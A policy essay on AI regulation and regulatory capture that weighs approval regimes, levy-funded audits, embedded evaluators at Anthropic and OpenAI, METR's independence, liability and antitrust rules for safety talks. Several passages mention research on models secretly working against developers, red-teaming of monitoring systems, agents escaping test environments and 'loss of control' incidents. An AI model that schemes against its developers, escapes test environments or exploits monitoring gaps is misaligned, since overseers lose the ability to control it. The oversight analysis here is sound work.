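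Companies that lobby the US government must file reports on what they lobbied about. Macedoni and Weinberger started with about 2.3 million reports from 1999 to 2020 and kept the 127,850 that concerned regulation and came from companies with published accounts. Few reports state a position clearly, and searching for words such as "support" misreads many of them. One company, for example, wrote "support" next to a resolution that rejected an environmental finding, which meant it opposed the regulation. So Macedoni and Weinberger read about 3,000 reports themselves and trained software on the results. The software agreed with them 81 to 86 percent of the time.

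Larger firms were more likely to support stricter rules. Macedoni and Weinberger write in ProMarket that in a later version of their study, which used over 20,000 reports, companies at the 75th percentile of sales were 12 percentage points more likely to support them than companies at the 25th. The link was stronger in concentrated industries and where compliance costs were mostly fixed. The economists also checked whether large firms supported rules in order to shape them, advertise their quality or improve their reputation, and none of these motives explained the pattern.

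The study may overstate companies' support for stricter rules. Among the reports with a clear position that the two economists read, about 79 percent supported stricter rules, compared with about 97 percent of those that the software classified in the 2024 version. The software may have been too quick to find support, or companies may write more vaguely when they oppose something. The comparison between large and small firms is valid only if these errors don't depend on firm size. The study also ends in 2020 and includes only companies that publish accounts, so it leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic.

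The paper's second finding fits AI better than the first. Firms with heavy physical investment and a lot of debt tended to oppose regulation, even after allowing for size, while firms with flexible assets tended to support it. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon own enormous data centres and have mostly resisted binding rules. OpenAI and Anthropic, which are smaller and reached the frontier largely on rented computers, are now asking for rules. The resemblance could be a coincidence, since safety tests don't require companies to rebuild their data centres.

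Dean Ball, who opposes a central AI regulator, writes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that technology companies have been "remarkably unlikely" to lobby for regulatory moats in recent decades. He is more worried that other groups, such as lawyers, teachers and the healthcare industry, would use a regulator to protect themselves from AI. None of the episodes above tests that concern, but if he is right, people who worry only about lobbying by AI companies are overlooking other groups.

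### Counting capture

Birhane and colleagues tried to map how AI companies influence regulation. They listed 27 mechanisms, including lobbying, private meetings, political donations, and hiring officials, then searched 100 news articles for them and found 249 instances. The most common accompanying argument, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 percent of the articles.

The total of 249 is weak evidence of how much capture there is, and Birhane and colleagues state that they did not try to measure that. They took 25 of their 100 articles from a collection that researchers had compiled on capture, and the other 75 from Reuters coverage around three AI summits. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the first group and 3 percent of the second, so the totals depend heavily on which articles they chose.

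Labelling the articles required difficult judgements. Two people labelled each of the 100 articles independently. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles and had none in common for 35, and they settled the differences by discussion. One mechanism is "playing victim", or complaining publicly about unfair rules, so a company that complained about a truly bad rule would be counted.

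Most of the mechanisms are ways to escape or weaken rules. The list does not include asking for strict rules to hurt rivals, so the study can't show whether companies do this. It does support the view that the AI industry has mostly used its influence against regulation.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) counted the sources cited in 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI. Allowing for length, businesses supplied less evidence than others, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. This counts against the idea that companies overwhelm officials with technical material, at least in public comments. Anyone can submit these comments, but companies need them less because they can get private meetings.

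### Which theory fits which company

| Company and period | What it asked for | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2022–2023 | Licences in the US, lighter duties in the EU | Mostly fear of regulation |
| OpenAI, 2024–2025 | No SB 1047, no prior approval, federal law in place of state laws | Fear of regulation |
| OpenAI, since September 2026 | National rules for the few strongest developers | Unclear: alarm, reputation or a moat |
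| Anthropic, since 2024 | A weaker SB 1047, then SB 53, then national rules | Sincere concern or a moat, but not fear |
| Google and Microsoft, 2021–2025 | EU duties for their customers, a ban on state laws | Fear of regulation |
| Meta and Andreessen's firm, since 2024 | No SB 1047, friendlier lawmakers | Fear of regulation |

Anthropic is the only company in the table whose behaviour over several years the moat theory could explain, but the theory fit poorly until 2026. Anthropic asked for a weaker SB 1047 and then supported a law that exempts small firms. Its requests since June 2026 fit the theory better, because Amodei now wants standards that developers of open models may be unable to meet and an agency that can stop training. The timing is consistent both with the view that Anthropic changed its mind because of the danger and with the view that it did so because it had taken the lead.

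Public statements can't settle this because they cost companies so little. Suppose a law would cost a company $200 million, and the company's endorsement raises the law's chance of passing by one percentage point. The endorsement's expected cost is $2 million, which may be less than the good publicity is worth before a share sale. Wei and colleagues note that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private, although they rely mostly on press reports.

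Official records often don't show which side a company took, because lobbying reports don't have to include it. In the 2024 version of Macedoni and Weinberger's study, the software could find a position in only about 27 percent of the federal lobbying reports. A company can also leave its opposition to a trade association, which speaks for all its members without revealing what each one wants.

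## Rules that could protect the public without protecting incumbents

Lawmakers don't need to know what AI companies privately want if they pass rules that are worth having whatever the companies' motives. Such rules should make serious harm less likely without stopping competent newcomers from starting or growing. Most existing laws rely on size exemptions to protect newcomers, which works only as long as small companies can't build dangerous models.

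### Approval with help for newcomers

*Certified Safe* (2024) describes an approval regime in detail and borrows much of its procedure from the way the Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft. The process has four stages:

1. A developer that plans a training run above a computation threshold applies for permission to start. It describes the model, the timetable, the abilities it expects and its security measures.
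2. While the model trains, the regulator monitors the run and lists what the developer must show before release. The developer plans experiments to meet each requirement.
3. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the model passes, the regulator sets conditions for its release and for the safety work that must follow.

Much of the paperwork overlaps with training, so the developer waits less at the end than it would if the process began at release.

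This option offers the most protection if the experiments work, because a model that fails them never reaches the public. But *Certified Safe* names reliable experiments and a complete list of requirements among the main unsolved challenges. It also warns that a company could break the rules by using an unapproved model internally.

Approval is also the option most likely to keep newcomers out. A government could waive a small developer's fees, pay for its tests and lend it staff who know the procedure. The FDA, for example, charges more than $4 million to review a new drug that needs clinical data, but a small company can get the fee waived for its first application. But a startup that spends $10 million a month loses $30 million during a three-month wait, so a $4 million waiver covers less than a seventh of what the delay costs. Lent staff can shorten the wait, but they should not also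 decide the case, since people who helped write an application will be reluctant to reject it.

A legal deadline for the agency's decision would help newcomers. The US drug law of 1938 gave the FDA 60 days to reject an unsafe drug, and Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962. The risk is that an overworked agency lets something dangerous through when time runs out. Officials can also get around a deadline, as Frances Kelsey did when she kept thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly asking its maker for more information, which restarted the clock each time. She was right to delay the drug, but an official could do the same to a startup with a safe model. An AI law could therefore require the agency to publish its reasons for every extension. It could also forbid the agency to reject a model because the market already has enough developers. The Civil Aeronautics Board could turn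 airlines away on that ground.

### Audits that a public body pays for

The Illinois law lets developers hire their own auditors, and an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

There is good evidence on this from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. Esther Duflo and three other economists ran a two-year experiment there that randomly assigned auditors to some factories. A central fund paid these auditors, and other inspectors re-checked some of their readings. The assigned auditors were 80 percent less likely to pass a factory that was breaking the limits, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors. Checking the work of AI auditors would also be harder, because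 inspectors can measure smoke a second time but there is no agreed way to measure how likely a company is to lose control of its models.

A fund like this can also remove most of the barrier to entry if the regulator collects the money in proportion to revenue, as with its own costs. A company that has just crossed the $500 million line would then pay a tiny fraction of what the largest companies pay, instead of the full price of an audit.

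Fees can themselves lead to regulatory capture. The FDA depends on drug fees that Congress renews every five years, after the agency has negotiated their terms with the industry. Lawmakers could avoid this by writing the fee formula into permanent law, so that the regulator never has to bargain with companies over its budget.

### What embedded evaluators can see

An auditor mostly checks documents, whereas an embedded evaluator works inside the company for months. Anthropic announced the most extensive such arrangement so far in October 2026. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six employees of METR, the nonprofit that Sacks accused of being too close to Anthropic, have company computers, office space and access to internal systems similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Other evaluators have less access.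 SecureBio, for example, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report on chemical and biological weapons and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with four "embedded assessors". ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research is examining whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR is studying alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for success. Transluce is looking for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire analyses what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

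Critics say OpenAI's assessment program falls short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman promised in September. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI in many cases approves the members of the research teams and chooses which staff they can speak to. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researcher Sydney Von Arx said that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that assessors can ask to talk to other employees.

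Apollo has published its terms, which Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes, so they can be compared with METR's at Anthropic:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Talking to staff | Employees may share information as they would with a colleague | Pre-approved employees; OpenAI must be told before substantive talks with others |
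| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds because of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property |
| What the company can redact | Information in narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Evaluator's answer to a redaction | Can say publicly whether it was justified, without revealing the content | Can explain how it affects the conclusions |

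Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. This protects OpenAI from gossip, but it also weakens the main advantage of having Apollo's staff on site, that a worried employee can tell them something the documents leave out. Mowshowitz still welcomes the programme because OpenAI did it voluntarily.

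### Who decides what to redact

METR had already finished a separate project at Anthropic when the debate about OpenAI's terms began. From August to October, it studied internal data on how fast Anthropic's models were improving. It estimated that the pace had roughly doubled, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, mostly from using AI in the work. It also found that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

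Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for these conclusions. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR admits the public must therefore trust its judgement more than is ideal. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts. "We redacted a lot," he wrote, because the material was commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster.

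The company has both a commercial and a safety reason for secrecy here, so an outsider can't tell whether the safety reason alone would have justified it. METR can object in public, but it can't reveal the disputed material. A better rule would let an official with no stake in the company read the full report and rule on disputed redactions. That official would need strict security, because the report would be valuable to a rival or a foreign government.

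### Is METR independent?

The charge about METR's funding spread in September, when the Substack writer Kevin Bass called for a congressional investigation. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* summarises his argument without vouching for it. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, transferred a stake in Anthropic to a nonprofit vehicle. Bass says that this wealth helps to fund the Good Ventures Foundation and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which in turn support METR. He considers METR's reviews of Anthropic suspiciously positive and thinks this funding explains them.

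METR says that it has never accepted funding from AI companies, though it uses "significant free tokens" from them. Its supporters include the Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and the UK's AI Security Institute. It also refuses donations made "by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees", according to METR's *Why donate?*. Karnofsky and his wife, Daniela Amodei, both work at Anthropic, so METR would now refuse any donation that either of them made or directed.

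Apart from the tokens, these statements answer the claim that Anthropic pays METR, but they don't settle whether Anthropic's shareholders do. METR's list of supporters doesn't name Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving, but it ends with "many others" and includes pooled funds, which combine money from several donors. The ban covers employees and doesn't mention shareholders.

Protos cites an estimate that the couple's donated stake was at most 0.8 percent of Anthropic, worth about $7.7 billion at the company's $965 billion valuation. If a favourable safety review raised the share price by 1 percent, a stake of that size would gain about $77 million, more than the roughly $71 million in new commitments METR received over six months. Moskovitz says the shares are entirely in the foundation and bring him no personal benefit. A foundation can still want its assets to grow, though there is no evidence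 that this one has tried to influence METR.

METR's published work is evidence against the charge that it is lenient. In May, METR (2026) wrote of the section on automated research in an Anthropic risk report, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Among its criticisms was the small sample in a survey Anthropic had relied on. In March, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several new vulnerabilities. The November report is weaker evidence of independence, because it came out in the month Anthropic sold shares to the public, and investors might welcome news that a company is improving its products twice as fast as before. Bias could also affect which questions METR chooses to ask, and its published answers can't rule that out.

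Anthropic itself lists four conditions for a good evaluator. They are expertise, independence from the company, enough access and freedom to publish, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). A law could make independence easier to check with rules such as these:

- A public agency pays evaluators from a levy on large developers and buys their tokens at the normal price.
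- Evaluators name every large donor, including those behind pooled funds, and refuse money from anyone with a substantial stake in a company they evaluate.
- The agency assigns evaluators by lot from an approved list and rotates them. A company can object only by showing a conflict of interest.
- Evaluators wait a year before taking a job at a company they have inspected.

The last rule addresses Karpf's worry that evaluators would soften their reports in the hope of a better-paid job at an AI lab. Much stricter rules would leave too few evaluators. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind, and that she says METR has struggled to hire enough researchers despite the money it has raised. A permanent ban on former lab employees would have excluded Barnes, who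 founded METR.

Public appointment also carries a risk, because a president could fill the approved list with allies. Choosing from the list by lot limits an official's influence over a particular case, but someone still has to write the list. The law should therefore set the qualifications and let rejected applicants appeal.

Hosting six evaluators is a small expense for a company that spends billions on training. A newcomer may worry more about leaks, since its best hope of catching up may be a single idea and the evaluators' organisation could also be evaluating its rivals. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic's arrangement deals with this by separating the METR team from METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. The agency would also have to send its scarce evaluators where the danger is greatest. If they went first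 to companies that already knew them, a newcomer could end up waiting.

### Liability alongside regulation

Amodei wants companies that obey every AI rule to remain liable for careless harm, with responsibility divided according to fault, and Mowshowitz strongly agrees.

Audits and lawsuits work better together. An audit produces records that a victim could not get alone, and a lawsuit gives the company a reason to care what the audit finds. In November, for example, California sued OpenAI. Its attorney general said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. Courts could strengthen the link between audits and lawsuits by presuming that a company was careless if it failed to keep the incident records the law requires. They could treat a clean audit as evidence of care, but not as proof.

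Liability raises the barrier to entry very little, because a company pays nothing in advance. One large case can ruin a startup, but only if the startup has caused harm and a court finds it at fault, or if it can't afford to defend itself. Liability does little about disasters whose damages exceed the company's assets, so it can't replace testing of the most capable models.

### Private regulators that compete

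Governments could also license several private regulators and require each AI company to use one. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) traces this idea, called regulatory markets, to a 2019 proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic. The government sets the safety targets, and the private regulators compete to find good ways of checking whether companies meet them. Competition could lower prices and produce regulators that specialise in small developers. But because companies choose their regulator, it could also reward whichever one is most lenient.

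Bova and colleagues modelled how the government should pay these regulators. In their model, a regulator decides whether to invest in good detection methods, and AI companies see that decision before they choose how safe to be. As an invented example, suppose good methods cost $1 million per company. If the government pays a bounty for each unsafe company caught, a regulator that invests deters companies from being unsafe, so it earns no bounties and loses $1 million per company. It then stops investing, and the companies become unsafe again.

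Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators unless the government finds that they missed unsafe behaviour they should have caught. At $2 million per company, a good regulator keeps $1 million after its costs. A lax one saves those costs and keeps the full $2 million whenever the government fails to notice. Being lax is therefore more profitable unless the government catches more than half of its failures. At $5 million per company, the government has to catch only a little over a fifth of them. But in the model, generous payments also lead regulators to slow companies down even when the risk is low.

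The government therefore still needs skilled inspectors of its own, a point Bova and colleagues also make. In their simulations, regulatory markets do better than direct government regulation when nobody knows how large the risks are. However, the simulations assume 50 regulators and 50 AI companies, far more than the frontier has, and match companies to regulators instead of letting companies choose. The results therefore don't show whether lenient regulators would attract more companies.

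Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes a voluntary version. A private body authorised by the government would certify developers that opt in, and in return the law would protect them from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Developers would still face other kinds of liability, such as under civil rights law.

A newcomer can decline the certificate, so the legal barrier to entry is low. A company that expects $50 million a year in misuse claims would pay $20 million for certification, while one that expects $1 million would go without. But customers might insist on a certificate, much as cautious website operators chose big suppliers after the GDPR.

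The effect on safety depends almost entirely on the certifiers. A certified company has less to fear from misuse, so a lenient certifier would be selling immunity to companies that had done little to prevent harm. Ball includes safeguards against certifiers competing to be lenient. One strong safeguard would be to cancel the legal protection of every company a certifier covers if the government revokes the certifier's licence, since companies would then avoid certifiers that looked careless. Even so, granting legal protection in return for certification is the opposite of what Amodei proposes, and an injured person would lose a claim in return for an inspection they never saw.

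### Publicly funded computing

Governments can lower the barrier to entry directly by giving researchers and small companies access to computing power. California's SB 53, for example, set up a group to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute.

Such programmes are too small to create a new frontier developer. If a frontier training run costs about $2 billion, as the trend in training costs suggests, a $1 billion fund would pay for half of one, or for 100 projects at $10 million each. The money would therefore do far more for universities, safety researchers and developers of smaller models. Race models suggest that bringing another company to the frontier could increase the danger, so the government could make safety testing a condition of large grants.

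Evaluators may be the best recipients of publicly funded computing. METR relies on free tokens from the companies it examines, and a company that disliked a report could stop providing them. A public allowance would remove that pressure without giving any developer an advantage. The people who allocate computing time to other applicants could favour their friends, so they would need published criteria and perhaps a lottery among qualified applicants.

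### Expiry dates and scheduled review

An expiry date guards against a rule outliving its purpose. The law that deregulated American airlines in 1978 also set a date for abolishing the Civil Aeronautics Board, which closed at the start of 1985.

Expiry dates can also end useful rules by accident. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 let companies exchange technical warnings about attacks without breaking antitrust law. It lapsed in autumn 2025, when Congress missed the deadline during a government shutdown, and lawmakers revived it about six weeks later. Expiry dates also help industries that dislike a law, because blocking a renewal is much easier than winning a repeal.

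Lawmakers could therefore give different duties different expiry dates. A requirement for government permission could end after, say, four years unless Congress renewed it, because it is the duty most likely to keep newcomers out. Incident reports could continue indefinitely, because they cost little and supply the evidence for the review. The review should be able to raise or lower thresholds, unlike the one in the FRONTIER Act, which could only raise them. Reviewers should also publish how long approvals took for small and large companies, how many newcomers applied, and which dangers the tests found, so that the review doesn't rest mostly on lobbying.

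### How rivals can talk about safety

If one company learns how its agents escaped a test environment, its rivals need to know, and the Sherman Act doesn't forbid telling them. The government's 2014 policy on cybersecurity, which Mondaq describes as a useful model, encourages companies to share technical information such as signs of an attack and ways to stop it. The policy treats information about prices, output, costs, customers and strategic plans differently.

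By that logic, AI companies can probably already compare methods for detecting deceptive models or defeating attacks on their safeguards. Exchanging release dates or computing budgets is much riskier, because these resemble output and strategic plans. Agreeing to delay releases is riskier still. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors in November whether the law should treat such a slowdown as ordinary safety cooperation or as conduct that needs special protection. Officials haven't settled the question either.

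Companies have had little official guidance on cooperating with competitors since December 2024, when the Biden administration withdrew the general guidelines. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* reported that the antitrust agencies asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026 but had not issued one by the summer. One think tank proposed allowing research partnerships whose members have up to 25 percent of the market. That would be little use to the frontier companies, since Anthropic alone handled 30 percent of the tokens on Vercel's service in July.

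Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, has said that any frontier lab with a concern "would get a meeting". A company can also request a business review, in which it describes a planned project and asks whether the department would object. But the department's answer doesn't bind private plaintiffs, such as the four consumers who sued over the slowdown. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act limits what such plaintiffs can win from registered research ventures to actual damages instead of triple damages.

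Safety talks are less likely to turn into a cartel if the companies control neither the agenda nor the outcome. Ball suggests that a government body or a private regulator could act as an intermediary. Each company would report its problems to the intermediary, which would pass on the technical lessons without the trade secrets. A public official could run any joint meetings and publish the minutes, delaying the release of details that would help attackers. Each company would then decide on its own what to do. If every company needed to slow down, a government agency would impose the delay by rule after taking public comments.

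The talks also have to be open to outsiders. As AI Central points out, a company that helps to set a safety threshold can influence whether a competitor's model clears it. Its example is Project Glasswing, an Anthropic-led group that searches important software for flaws. Members get access to Mythos Preview, a model that the public can't use, and a ProMarket analysis argued that the arrangement might break the Sherman Act. Any developer that meets basic security requirements, including those with open-weight models, should therefore be able to join safety talks on the same terms as the leaders. The lessons should also reach developers too small to send anyone.

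### The options compared

| Option | Does it reduce the danger? | Does it raise a barrier to entry? | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval with help for small entrants | Greatly, if the tests work | Yes; subsidies cover fees better than delays | Reliable tests, deadlines, published reasons |
| Audits funded by a levy that rises with size | Moderately | Very little | An agency that chooses the auditors and doesn't bargain over its budget |
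| Embedded evaluators that a public body appoints | Moderately to greatly | Little, if only frontier developers host them | Enough evaluators, broad access, a neutral judge of redactions |
| Liability alongside regulation | Moderately; least for the largest disasters | Little | Records that victims can use in court |
| Compulsory private regulators that compete | Uncertain | Some; small developers must pay one too | A government that catches lenient regulators |
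| Ball's voluntary certificates | Uncertain; certified companies face fewer lawsuits | Little, unless customers insist on certificates | Certifiers that lose their licence for leniency |
| Publicly funded computing | Little directly; more if evaluators use it | No, it lowers one | Fair allocation |
| Expiry dates and scheduled review | Not directly; a lapse could increase it | No, it can remove one | Published data and timely renewal |
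| Safety talks through an intermediary | Somewhat | Little, if any developer can join | Independent decisions and no exchange of business plans |
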